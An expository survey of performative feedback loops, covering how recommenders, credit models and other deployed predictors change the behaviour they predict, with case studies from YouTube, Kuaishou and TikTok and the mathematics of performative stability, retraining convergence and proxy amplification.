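# Performative feedback loops between deployed AI agents and the institutions they act on

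## What a performative feedback loop is

A performative feedback loop forms when an AI system changes the behaviour of the people or organisations it acts on, and their new behaviour shapes the data, rules and rewards the system faces next. Social scientists knew of this effect long before machine learning. For example, a rumour that a bank is failing can lead depositors to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals can make a sound bank fail. Automated systems repeat the loop far more often. A program that ranks videos, screens job applicants or checks medical bills makes the same kind of decision repeatedly, and its operators update it based on the results.

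### One loop, followed once round

Until 2012 YouTube's suggestions favoured videos that attracted clicks, which a creator could get with a misleading title or a racy thumbnail. The company then switched to watch time, the minutes viewers spend on the site after clicking, and explained the change to creators that September (YouTube, 2012). Search ranking also moved to watch time, and YouTube summed up the early results as "less clicking, more watching".

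Creators were already adjusting the length of their videos. Some had shortened them so that viewers would finish more of each one, while others had padded theirs to collect more minutes of viewing. YouTube warned both groups that this might not work. Some years later, longer videos were clearly in favour. In Digiday's *Creators are making longer videos to cater to the YouTube algorithm*, the comedian Cody Ko described going from six or seven minutes a video to between 12 and 16. Ranking was only part of the reason, since a video longer than ten minutes could also carry several advertisements in the middle.

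A ranker's effect on such a catalogue is easier to see on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (Zhan, Pei and colleagues, 2022) used more than 20 billion observations to show that people spend more time on longer videos. This is partly because, of two videos that interest a viewer equally, the longer one can take up more minutes. A model that optimises for watch time therefore shows more long videos, which then make up more of the data for the next round of training. A standard training method adds to this bias by weighting each video by the minutes watched. Over 11 months, Kuaishou's recommendations shifted towards longer videos. The shift alone doesn't show how much was due to the ranker and how much to a change in what creators uploaded, and in a working loop each reinforces the other.

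Viewers' habits also enter the data. In a randomised experiment in 2022, a large Chinese short-video platform gave a small ranking boost, between 1 and 5 a.m., to clips of celebrities telling viewers to go to bed. Each treated user got at most one boosted clip, while a typical user of the platform sees about 400 videos a day. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compared 100,000 treated users with 100,000 others and found that night-time use rose by 14.75% during the campaign and was still 3.6% higher eight weeks after the boost ended. The treated users' feeds had also shifted towards games, anime and celebrity content, and Luo, Yao and Zhang conclude that the recommender had learned from the responses to the reminders. That inference is indirect, because a lasting change in the viewers' own tastes would also have altered their feeds. Either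 way, a brief change in what people saw led to a lasting change in what the system showed them.

### The terms

A *deployed AI agent* is an AI system in use that chooses, ranks, writes, buys or files on someone's behalf, such as YouTube's ranker. An *institution* is an organisation or rule-governed arrangement that allocates something of value. Platforms such as YouTube allocate attention and advertising money, employers allocate jobs, and insurers allocate payments.

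A *goal* is what the institution wants, which is often hard to measure, and a *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for it. It is open to dispute which goal watch time stands in for. *Agentic AI* (2026) gives two explanations for YouTube's switch from clicks to watch time: that minutes were a better sign that viewers liked what they found, and that minutes convert more directly into advertising. A padded video that people sit through can fail the first goal while serving the second. Anyone who claims that a loop has corrupted a proxy therefore has to say which goal they mean.

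A prediction or decision rule is *performative* if using it changes what it predicts or judges. The change can make a prediction more accurate or less accurate. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives an example of each. A video recommender's forecast that someone will like a video helps make them click on it, while a traffic service's forecast that a road will be empty leads drivers to fill it.

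*Co-adaptation* means that two or more parties change their behaviour in response to each other's changes. A creator and a platform co-adapt when the creator changes their videos to suit the ranking formula, and the platform then retrains the ranker on those videos or rewrites the formula because of them. If the formula stays fixed, only the creator is adapting.

### Predictions, gaming and rule changes

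Three different processes can produce the same shift in the data, and writers often run them together.

A prediction can change its own outcome without anyone acting strategically to influence it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two hospital examples. A model that forecasts death may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and when the patient dies, the forecast is recorded as correct. A model that forecasts readmission may prompt follow-up care that keeps the patient at home, so a useful forecast is recorded as an error.

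Gaming requires people who know or can guess the rule and who act to get a better result from it. Researchers study this as *strategic classification*. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) contrasts a loan applicant who opens extra credit lines to look more creditworthy with a student who prepares for college admission. The credit lines do not improve the applicant's ability to repay, whereas the student may learn something. Both have the same incentive, and an institution that sees only the score cannot tell which kind of response it has encouraged.

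The institution can also change the rule itself. In May 2023 TikTok began paying creators through a programme that required, among other things, videos longer than one minute. Corso, Pierri and de Francisci Morales (2024), in *Conspiracy Theories and Where to Find Them on TikTok*, drew random samples of about 10,000 American videos from the month before and the month after. The share longer than one minute rose from 0.39% to 1.03%, while the median length rose only from 13.4 to 14.7 seconds. Few creators therefore responded, at least in the first month, and some of the rise could have other causes because there was no comparison group.

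YouTube is an example in the other direction. Little Dot Studios, which manages more than 800 channels there, reported that viewing of videos over two hours long fell by more than 90% within three months of a January 2025 update to the recommendation system. The average length of a recommended video fell from 80 minutes to 40, and creators who wanted to keep their audience had to make shorter videos. But Tubefilter's *Little Dot’s new data digs into YouTube viewer habits across video lengths* (2026) dates the boom in very long videos to May–November 2024, so the update may have hastened a decline that had already begun.

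The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Keeping a ranking formula secret makes it harder to game, but secrecy doesn't help when doctors act on a prediction that a patient will die.

### Where the idea comes from

The oldest part of the theory is about forecasts. Oskar Morgenstern, an economist who later helped to found game theory, argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone, because any forecast with enough authority would change the activity it described. Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) gave sociology its version of the idea, using the parable of a solvent bank destroyed by a rumour. Merton observed that predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit, whereas a prediction about people becomes part of their situation. In a footnote, he named the opposite case the "suicidal prophecy", which changes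 behaviour so that the prediction fails to come true. The handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) records that later authors rediscovered the idea under other names, including Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect".

Merton's main application of the idea already involves an institution and its data. White trade unionists in the United States excluded Black workers on the grounds that they broke strikes. Exclusion left those workers few ways into industrial jobs other than strikebreaking, which then seemed to confirm the unionists' belief. As evidence that the exclusion came first, Merton noted that Black strikebreaking had virtually disappeared in industries where unions had begun to admit Black members, a change that records collected under exclusion could not have shown.

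In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered Morgenstern with a theorem. If *ŷ* is the published forecast and *R*(*ŷ*) is the outcome that follows its publication, both on a scale from 0 to 1, then the forecast comes true when *ŷ* = *R*(*ŷ*). As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain, such a value must exist whenever *R* is continuous, because an unbroken curve from the left edge of a square to the right edge has to meet the diagonal, where *ŷ* = *R*(*ŷ*).

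Suppose the load on a road after a public forecast *ŷ* is *R*(*ŷ*) = 0.9 − 0.5*ŷ*. A forecast of 0.9 keeps enough drivers away that the load is only 0.45, but a forecast of 0.6 produces a load of exactly 0.6. If drivers instead all switch at a threshold, so that the load is 0.9 after any forecast below 0.5 and 0.3 after any other, no published forecast can be right. Merton's bank has two self-consistent forecasts, because it survives if the forecast is calm and fails if the forecast is a run. The theorem shows that an accurate public forecast can exist, but not that it is the only one or that the outcome is good.

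A second strand concerns measures. Goodhart's law began as a remark about monetary policy by the British economist Charles Goodhart, who said that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. The psychologist Donald Campbell reached a broader version in his work on social programmes. Campbell's law, from *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976), holds that the more people rely on a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor, as in the familiar case of teaching to the test.

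How much damage this does depends on how closely the proxy tracks the goal. Braganza (2019), in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, represents the two as directions with an angle *g* between them and defines the information in the proxy as *i* = cos *g*. At 60 degrees *i* is 0.5, so work aimed purely at the proxy advances the goal half as much as work aimed directly at the goal. At 90 degrees it contributes nothing, and beyond that it does harm. In the paper's simulations, competitors settle at a limited level of corruption, which depends on *i* and on how much they care about doing the job well. This result comes from a model, and Braganza acknowledges that corruption is hard to measure in practice because whatever is easy to quantify tends to end up in the proxy.

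In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues formalized performativity in machine learning by letting the distribution of the data depend on the deployed model, whereas standard theory had treated it as fixed. Their framework, performative prediction, covers both self-fulfilling forecasts and attempts to game the model, and its main early results concern what happens when the model is repeatedly retrained. The basic version assumes a constant measure of success, so it doesn't cover an institution that switches its measure from clicks to watch time.

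### Where a loop passes through a decision system

Automated decisions involve several steps, and a decision can feed back into most of them. Pagan and colleagues sorted these feedback loops into five types and checked the scheme against 27 recent papers, many of them on algorithmic fairness. They also simulated each type on a recommender that shows an item to any user whose predicted interest exceeds 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The simulation had 1,000 users in two groups.

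| Loop | What the decision changes | Example | Result in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who applies, or stays | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them | The less interested group shrinks from 504 users to 89 |
| Individual | The people themselves | News recommendations shift a reader's opinions | Interests polarise |
| Feature | The measurements of people | A repaid loan raises a credit score | An initial underestimate of one group's interest disappears |
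| Outcome | The result that the model predicts | A high interest rate pushes a borrower into default | Predictions settle about 0.2 away from true interest |
| Model | The training data, and through them the learned rule | A lender observes repayment only from people who received loans | Errors vanish quickly for one group and slowly for the other |

Pagan and colleagues call a loop adversarial when people respond strategically, though the term doesn't imply malice. The college applicant who learns more creates an adversarial individual loop, and the borrower who opens extra credit lines creates an adversarial feature loop.

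The simulations' results follow from their assumptions. For instance, interests polarise because the code moves each user's interest towards whatever the system recommends. The results still count against the idea that feedback is a fault in itself, since the feature loop removed an initial error. Engineers call a loop positive when it amplifies a change and negative when it dampens one, but other writers use "negative" to mean harmful, so "reinforcing" and "damping" are clearer terms.

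None of the five loops includes a decision by the institution to rewrite its own rule, so the threshold stays at 0.5 however users behave. Real institutions do change their rules. Seven years after YouTube's switch to watch time, Fortune (2019) reported that critics inside and outside the company blamed the measure for rewarding outlandish and offensive videos, and that YouTube was working on a replacement called "quality watch time".

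### When both sides adapt

If YouTube had frozen its ranker in 2012, creators would have lengthened their videos until an extra minute cost more than it earned, and watch time would have levelled off. If the catalogue had stayed the same while the ranker kept learning, the ranker could have raised watch time only by reshuffling existing videos. When both can change, each affects the benefit of changing the other. A ranker that has learned to favour length makes padding more profitable, and a catalogue full of padding gives the ranker more long videos to promote. YouTube can also respond by discouraging what creators are doing, as it did when their success at attracting clicks led it to stop rewarding clicks.

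Most of the evidence so far shows only one side adapting at a time. The harder and more central question for these loops is when mutual adaptation raises a proxy further than one-sided adaptation would, and when the response lowers it again.

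## What happens when a model is retrained on data it has changed

In the simplest loop to analyse, one learner keeps retraining and a population reacts to each model by a fixed rule. Perdomo and colleagues analysed this case first, and it serves as a baseline for loops in which the institution also rewrites its rules.

### The framework

A model is a list of numbers, its parameters, written *θ*. A *loss* scores each prediction against what happened, with lower scores being better, and a model's *risk* is its average loss on a body of data. Perdomo and colleagues describe how the data depends on the model with a *distribution map*, *D*, where *D*(*θ*) is the distribution of data that appears after someone deploys *θ*. Risk(*θ*, *D*(*φ*)) is the average loss of model *θ* on the data that results from deploying model *φ*.

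Their simulation of loan applications uses a concrete distribution map. Applicants want a low predicted risk of default, and the effort of changing their features (such as the number of credit lines) grows with the square of the change. If the bank's model is linear with weights *θ*, an applicant's best response is to move from *x* to *x* − *cθ*, where *c* is larger when features are easier to change. Applicants therefore shift a feature further when the bank gives it more weight.

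A model's *performative risk* is its risk on its own data:

PR(*θ*) = Risk(*θ*, *D*(*θ*))

Retraining doesn't minimise this quantity directly. The institution deploys a model *θ*ₜ, collects the resulting data, and fits whichever model would have done best on them. With "arg min" meaning the value of *θ* that gives the lowest result, the rule is:

*θ*ₜ₊₁ = arg min Risk(*θ*, *D*(*θ*ₜ))

A model *s* is *performatively stable* if retraining returns it unchanged, so that *s* = arg min Risk(*θ*, *D*(*s*)), where every candidate *θ* is evaluated on the data that results from deploying *s*. A *performatively optimal* model is arg min Risk(*θ*, *D*(*θ*)), where each candidate is evaluated on the data that would result from deploying that candidate.

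An institution can check whether its model is stable by refitting on data it already has and seeing whether any other model does better on that data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that it can't check whether the model is optimal this way, because it has no data on how people would behave under models it never deployed.

The framework also assumes that the population has no memory, so the environment reacts to each model "as if it were the first model deployed" (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*). The Chinese bedtime campaign would violate that assumption, because its effect on night-time viewing lasted for eight weeks after the campaign ended.

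### The coin example

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the two kinds of model with a biased coin. Each person has a feature *X*, which is either +1 or −1. The model gives an outcome of 1 a probability of ½ + *θX*, where *θ* is the weight it gives to the feature. The true probability is ½ + *μX* + *εθX*. The term *μ* is the effect *X* would have if the model ignored it, and *ε* is the share of the model's weight that becomes a real effect, so *ε* is a simple loop gain.

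Once the institution has deployed *θ*ₜ, the effect in the data is *μ* + *εθ*ₜ. Squared error is smallest when the model matches this effect, so retraining gives *θ*ₜ₊₁ = *μ* + *εθ*ₜ. With *μ* = 0.1, *ε* = 0.3 and a starting weight of zero, the next weights are 0.1, 0.13, 0.139 and 0.1417. They converge to the solution of *θ* = *μ* + *εθ*, which is *μ*/(1 − *ε*), or about 0.143.

To find the optimal model, we have to write the squared loss with the feedback included:

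PR(*θ*) = ¼ − 2*μθ* + (1 − 2*ε*)*θ*²

The model's expected error, including its effect on the coin, is lowest when the weight is *μ*/(1 − 2*ε*), or 0.25. The feedback strength *ε* is doubled because a larger weight changes the true probability as well as the prediction, and an outcome is easier to predict when its probability is further from ½. Retraining misses this benefit because it treats the coin as fixed.

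| Model | Weight *θ* | Prediction for *X* = +1 | True probability | Real effect of *X* | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores *X* | 0 | 50% | 60% | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| First fit | 0.1 | 60% | 63% | 0.13 | 0.234 |
| Stable | 0.143 | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.143 | 0.2296 |
| Optimal | 0.25 | 75% | 67.5% | 0.175 | 0.225 |

The stable model's probabilities are exactly right. The optimal model predicts 75% when the true probability is 67.5%, but it still has the lower loss because outcomes are easier to predict when it is deployed. The more likely outcome then occurs 67.5% of the time, compared with 64.3% under the stable model.

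An institution that happened to deploy the optimal model would probably abandon it when it retrained. On the data that model produces, its loss is 0.225, while a weight of 0.175 has a loss of only 0.219, so switching looks like an improvement. But the smaller weight also weakens the real effect of *X*, and the loss after deployment is 0.227. Further retraining leads back to the stable model and a loss of 0.2296.

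### Lower error through more predictable people

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the performative risk of a new model *θ* into two parts, taking the current model *φ* as the starting point:

PR(*θ*) = Risk(*θ*, *D*(*φ*)) + [Risk(*θ*, *D*(*θ*)) − Risk(*θ*, *D*(*φ*))]

The first term measures *learning*, meaning how well the new model fits people as they are now. The bracket measures *steering*, meaning how much the loss changes because people change. In the coin example, moving from the stable to the optimal model worsens the fit to current data, raising the loss from 0.2296 to 0.2411. Steering then lowers the loss by 0.0161, to 0.225.

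A model can lower its error by making people more predictable, even if it has learned nothing more about them. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) applies this point to online platforms. In a hypothetical example, a video platform rewards creators for consistency, which makes the popularity of their videos easier to forecast. A platform could do this without planning to. A company that picks the winner of a live A/B test judges each model on the behaviour it produces, so it can accidentally select a model because it steers users.

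Hardt and colleagues define a firm's *performative power* as the largest average change in people's data that any model available to it could cause, and they prove that this power limits how much the firm can gain from steering. A firm with little performative power can therefore do almost as well by fitting past data.

### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

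*ρ* = *Lβ*/*γ* < 1

The constant *L* measures how sensitive the population is to changes in the model. The "earth mover's distance" between the data that results from one model and the data that results from another is the least work needed to rearrange the first into the second, counting both how much has to move and how far. *L* is the largest this distance can be per unit of difference between the models. In the loan example, *L* grows as gaming gets easier.

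The constant *β* measures how strongly a shift in the data changes the slope of the loss. The constant *γ* measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. When *γ* is large, a given change in slope barely moves the best-fitting parameters.

The proof traces the effect of a change in the model through one round of retraining. If the model changes by one unit, the data move by at most *L*, the slope of the loss changes by at most *Lβ*, and the best-fitting model moves by at most *Lβ*/*γ*, which is *ρ*. Each round therefore multiplies the distance to the stable model by *ρ* or less. In the coin example, *β* and *γ* are both 2, so *ρ* equals the feedback strength *L*, which is 0.3, and four rounds close more than 99% of the gap. With *ρ* = 0.9, that could take 44 rounds.

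If any of these conditions fails, retraining can fail to converge. For example, if the loss is linear in *θ*, then *γ* is zero and the best model is always at one end of the permitted range. Perdomo and colleagues give such a case, in which retraining alternates between +1 and −1 no matter how weakly the population responds.

Engineers can raise *γ* by penalising large parameters, which is called regularisation. This can bring *ρ* below 1, but it also changes the parameters that retraining settles on. For example, adding a penalty of *θ*² to the coin's loss halves every fitted weight, so retraining settles at 0.059 when the real effect of *X* is 0.118. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that heavier penalties may remove the meaningful equilibria.

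### Decisions made at a cutoff

Many institutions act on a prediction only when it crosses a threshold. A school may offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a certain level, and a doctor may treat patients whose predicted risk is above a certain level.

An extreme example from Perdomo and colleagues can be illustrated with a school whose model makes the same graduation forecast *θ* for every student. If *θ* is below ½, the school helps all its students and they all graduate. Otherwise it helps none of them and none graduate. A forecast of 1 therefore produces a year with no graduates, retraining on that year gives a forecast of 0, and the next year everyone graduates. The forecasts alternate between 1 and 0 forever, each as wrong as possible, and no stable model exists.

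The convergence condition fails here because *L* has no upper limit. Moving the forecast from 0.499 to 0.501 changes the outcome from 1 to 0, which is 500 times the change in the forecast. A smaller step across the cutoff gives a larger ratio.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence that graduation rates jump at such a cutoff in Wisconsin's public schools, and treats cutoffs as a common source of discontinuity in the distribution map. I would be wary of assuming that every cutoff creates a discontinuity.

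If students' scores are well spread out, a small change in the model moves only a few of them across the cutoff, so the data shift gradually. *L* is then finite, though it may still be too large for retraining to converge. The sudden jump returns when many students share the same score.

### When effects are strong

If the response has no jumps, a stable model exists under mild conditions even when *ρ* is above 1. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that finding it is PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. Such problems always have a solution, but computer scientists know of no fast method that is sure to find it and doubt that such a method exists. The result holds for squared loss, for a population that responds linearly, and for values of *ρ* barely above 1 if the required precision is high enough.

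The proof reduces hard fixed-point problems to the problem of finding a stable model. A fixed point of a function *T* is an *x* for which *T*(*x*) = *x*. For any such *T*, we can define a population whose response to a model *x* is (1 − *λ*)*x* + *λT*(*x*), a small step from *x* towards *T*(*x*). A model is stable for this population only if it is a fixed point of *T*, so a fast way to find stable models would also solve the original problem. Because *λ* can be tiny, this works even when *ρ* is only slightly above 1. Anagnostides and colleagues also showed that, in the worst case, any method needs exponentially many rounds of refitting.

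These are worst cases, built from models with many parameters and from responses designed to be awkward. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) reaches a much more hopeful result by assuming more about the population. The assumption is that at least a small part of what the model predicts, such as the intrinsic quality of an item, doesn't depend on the model. Hardt calls this part a stable signal and proves that suitably regularised retraining converges to its direction, however large the model's influence. The direction fixes the relative weights of the features but not their overall size. That is enough for a linear ranker, because multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change the order.

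However, a stable signal is not necessarily one the institution wants. Long videos on Kuaishou get more watch time partly because they are long, and a retrained model could learn to favor length as readily as quality.

### Mixtures of models

The school with the cutoff has no stable model, but it can escape the cycle by keeping its old data. If it starts with a forecast of 1 and fits each later forecast to every year so far instead of only the latest, the forecasts become 0, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½ and so on, approaching ½. Good and bad years still alternate, but the average squared loss falls from 1 to about ¼. No single forecast does better than ½ on a record that is half successes and half failures.

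Farina and Perdomo turned this observation into a general theorem using *regret*. A learner's regret is the total loss of the models it deployed minus the total loss that the best single model in hindsight would have had on the same data. A *no-regret* algorithm is one whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Standard gradient descent is no-regret when the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped.

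The models that such an algorithm deploys over *T* rounds can be combined into a *mixture* by picking one of them at random for each prediction. On the data that this mixture produces, any single model would do better on average by at most the regret divided by *T*. Farina and Perdomo call the mixture performatively stable. The theorem holds for any distribution map, including one with jumps, because no-regret guarantees already cover an opponent who chooses each round's loss after seeing the learner's model, and a population that reacts to the model can't increase the learner's loss more than such an opponent could.

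The proof also extends to populations with memory, where the guarantee applies to the whole sequence of models. With little change, it covers several learners acting on one population.

### Treating people consistently

A mixture is awkward for an institution that has to treat similar cases the same way. In Farina and Perdomo's account of the school example, a random draw decides which model scores each student, and the student responds to that score. The guarantee covers the average over all students, but two students with identical records can land on opposite sides of the cutoff, so that one gets help and the other doesn't purely because of the draw. A lender that must give reasons for refusing a loan would face the same difficulty.

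The institution could instead draw one model for everyone and keep it for a year. Classmates would then get the same treatment, although students in different years might not. Using one model for everyone also fits the theorem better when people respond to the rule itself, because the theorem assumes that they respond to the model drawn. Loan applicants who know that a bank draws a fresh model for each of them will prepare for the whole mixture.

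*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) shows that when *ρ* is at most 1, an institution can get a single stable model by averaging the parameters of a slightly stronger kind of stable mixture. Averaging is not guaranteed to produce a stable model when effects are strong or abrupt. At the school with the cutoff, for example, it gives a forecast near ½, which the next retraining would replace.

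### How many models must an institution deploy?

Data are often cheap to collect, while deploying a new model is slow and expensive. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) compared two deployment schedules for the case where *ρ* is below 1. A "greedy" learner deploys an updated model after every new example, and a "lazy" one collects many examples between deployments. The lazy schedule needs far fewer deployments but more data. In the paper's experiments, the greedy schedule generally did better when the population responded weakly to the model, and the lazy one did better when it responded strongly.

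No-regret methods work for any response, but the number of deployments they need grows as a power of the required precision. A newer method by Farina and Perdomo needs only about *d* log(1/*ε*) deployments, where *d* is the number of parameters and *ε* now stands for the permitted error. The institution deploys a model from the middle of the region still under consideration, uses people's responses to estimate the slope of the loss, and discards the part of the region that lies uphill. It repeats these steps until the region is small enough, then calculates how often to use each model it has tried. Farina and Perdomo also proved that no method can do much better in the worst case when *ε* is below 1/*d*.

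For ten parameters and a permitted error of 0.001, *d* log(1/*ε*) gives about 69 deployments, ignoring constant factors. The no-regret route would take between a thousand and a million, depending on the loss. The advantage disappears for large models. With a million parameters, the formula gives about seven million deployments, whereas Farina and Perdomo suggest that a large social media platform might manage a few dozen a year.

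Both routes also require a convex loss. Without it, even an approximately stable mixture may not exist, and Farina and Perdomo construct a case in which every mixture falls short of stability by at least ¼. The loss of a neural network is generally not convex in its parameters, so these guarantees do not apply to the large networks behind many recommenders and language models.

### How bad a stable model can be

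A model is stable if retraining it on the data it has changed leaves it the same. A stable model isn't necessarily a good one, but in some cases it is. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues give the example of a travel-time forecast that keeps some drivers away when it predicts a slow trip. The stable forecast comes true exactly, like the road forecast of 0.6 in the previous section, so it has no error and is also optimal.

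Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that stable and optimal models lie close together when the population responds weakly and the loss is not too sensitive to the data. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) constructed a problem where these conditions don't hold and the only stable model has the highest performative risk of any model, by an arbitrarily large margin.

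A simple numerical example shows how this happens. Let the model be a single number *θ* between −10 and 10, let the population respond with *z* = 0.75*θ*, and let the loss be ½*θ*² − *θz*. Here *ρ* is 0.75, so retraining converges. At *θ* = 10 the loss is −25, the lowest possible once the population has responded. But on the data from that model, *θ* = 7.5 would have a loss of −28.1, so the institution switches to it. The population then responds to the new model, and the actual loss is −14.1. In each later round, the institution again switches models to lower its loss and ends up with a higher one. The model approaches zero, where the loss is also zero, the highest of any model.

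This unusual loss equals ½(*θ* − *z*)² − ½*z*², so it rewards both forecasting *z* accurately and pushing *z* further from zero. Retraining optimizes only for accuracy because it treats *z* as fixed. The example is therefore a warning mainly for institutions that gain from influencing people's behavior as well as predicting it, such as a platform that profits from watch time.

In this problem the stable model is the worst one available whenever *ρ* is above ½, and retraining still converges to it as long as *ρ* is below 1. Miller and colleagues prove that when *ρ* is below ½ and the response meets a further condition, the performative risk is convex, so an institution can find the optimal model by deploying small variations and keeping those that lower the risk. It can also estimate the distribution map and calculate the optimum from that. Either way, it has to learn how people respond to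 different models, which retraining alone does not take into account.

Even an optimal model is only guaranteed to have a low loss, and the loss is a proxy for what the institution wants. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that a school predicting dropout wants its predictions to change the outcome. Suppose that extra help raises a group's chance of graduating from 10% to 50%. The smallest possible squared error for that group rises from 0.09 to 0.25, because the students' outcomes are harder to predict. A school that selected its model by performative risk alone would choose the one that left these students without help.

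## When mutual adaptation amplifies a proxy and when it damps it

Retraining changes a model's parameters but not its measure of success. Many institutions also change how much they reward that measure, and the people they reward then respond to the change. A small linear model shows when this raises the proxy further and when it holds the proxy down. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates for any real institution.

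### A loop with two adapting sides

Suppose AI tools make it easier to produce whatever an institution measures, so that the proxy rises by *d* before anyone reacts. Let *p* be the total rise in the proxy, and *w* the rise in the reward for each unit of it. Producers, such as video creators or job applicants, add *r* units of the proxy for each unit of extra reward. The institution raises the reward by *s* for each unit of extra proxy, or lowers it if *s* is negative. Then

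*p* = *d* + *rw* and *w* = *sp*

Putting the second equation into the first gives

*p* = *d*/(1 − *rs*)

The product *rs* is the *loop gain*, the share of a change in the proxy that returns as a further change after one trip around the loop. It corresponds to *ε* in the coin example.

With *d* = 1, *r* = 0.8 and *s* = 0.75, the first unit of extra proxy leads the institution to raise the reward by 0.75, and producers respond with another 0.6. The next rounds add 0.36 and then 0.216, and the total approaches 2.5. If *s* is −0.75 instead, the institution cuts the reward and the extra proxy drops to 0.4. The institution then restores part of the reward and the extra proxy recovers to 0.76. The swings keep shrinking, and it settles at 0.625.

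| Who adapts | *r* | *s* | Loop gain | Total rise in the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producers only | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Institution only | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 1 |
| Both, with a reinforcing response | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| Both, with a damping response | 0.8 | −0.75 | −0.6 | 0.625 |

When only the producers can adapt, the reward never changes, so they have nothing new to respond to. When only the institution can adapt, it raises the reward but nobody produces more. The extra 1.5 in the third row therefore requires both sides to adapt.

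The total rise is very sensitive to the loop gain when the gain is close to 1. A gain of 0.8 gives a rise of 5, and a gain of 0.9 gives 10. In a damping loop, changing the gain from −0.6 to −0.9 only lowers the rise from 0.625 to 0.526. A small error in estimating *r* or *s* therefore causes a large forecast error when the loop is strongly reinforcing, but only a small one when it is damping.

Damping can still make the proxy unstable if it is strong and comes late. With *s* = −1.5, the loop gain is −1.2 and the resting point is about 0.45. If the institution reacts in full to last year's figure, the proxy overshoots the resting point by more each year, going from 1 to −0.2, then 1.24, then −0.49. If the proxy moves only halfway towards its new level each year, it goes from 1 to 0.4, then 0.46, and soon settles.

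### A test for joint amplification

A large rise in a proxy is weak evidence of a feedback loop. AI tools that directly raised output by 2.5 would produce the same total rise as tools that raised it by 1 in a loop with a gain of 0.6. The institution may also have raised the reward independently. If it adds 0.5 to the reward regardless of what producers do, they supply 0.4 more. Together with the tools' direct effect of 1, this raises the proxy by 1.4 without any feedback.

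Joint amplification means that the actual rise exceeds the rise that the same initial changes would have caused if the reward had not reacted to the proxy. In this example, the actual rise is 3.5, compared with 1.4 without that reaction. In the linear model, joint amplification happens exactly when *rs* is positive. Producers nearly always supply more of what pays more, so *r* is positive and amplification usually depends on the sign of *s*.

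The distinction is hard to draw in practice, as TikTok's decision to pay for videos longer than a minute shows. If TikTok made that decision because longer videos were already spreading, the decision is part of *s*. If it wanted longer videos regardless, the change came from outside the loop, and creators' response to it is evidence only about *r*.

### What stops a runaway loop

At a loop gain of exactly 1, every round adds as much as the one before, and the linear model has no finite resting point. Above 1, the additions grow. With a gain of 1.2, they are 1, 1.2, 1.44 and so on, while the formula gives −5, which the loop moves away from.

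No real proxy grows forever, so *r* or *s* must eventually fall. The simplest limit is the budget. Suppose *s* is 1.5 but the institution can't afford to raise the reward by more than 2. Producers then add 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and the proxy stops at 2.6. An institution that divides a fixed pot in proportion to output automatically damps the proxy, because the payment per unit falls as the total grows.

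Attention imposes a similar limit, since viewers have only so many hours to watch. Exit is another limit, because viewers can leave a site full of padded videos and creators can leave one that no longer pays for their time.

Competition can also change how producers respond. In Braganza's simulations, which match a pattern from laboratory contests, people try hardest when competition is moderate. When almost everyone will lose, extra effort improves a person's chances too little to be worthwhile. A journal or employer that keeps raising its standard as submissions improve may draw out more effort at first but discourage it later.

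These limits determine where an amplifying loop settles, and they have little to do with quality. If a platform's watch time stops rising at 2.6 because the reward budget has run out, that level may be far from the one that would serve its viewers best.

### Institutions that learn from a gameable signal

The sign of *s* depends partly on the institution's goal. The economists Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik studied an institution whose only goal is to make accurate decisions, such as a search engine meant to rank websites by quality while some owners tailor their pages to the ranking.

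Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, give each person two traits. The *natural action* is what the person would do if nobody rewarded the signal, and *gaming ability* is how easily they can push the signal above that level. As the reward for a high signal grows, the signal reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action. For example, raising the stakes of a test makes its scores depend more on who could pay for coaching and less on what students know.

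Frankel and Kartik (2022), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, then work out how heavily an institution should rely on such a signal. A person with natural action *η* and gaming ability *γ* sends the signal

*x* = *η* + *mβγ*

where *β* is the weight that the institution gives the signal and *m* measures how easy the signal is to manipulate. The institution allocates *βx* plus a constant, and its loss is the squared gap between that allocation and *η*.

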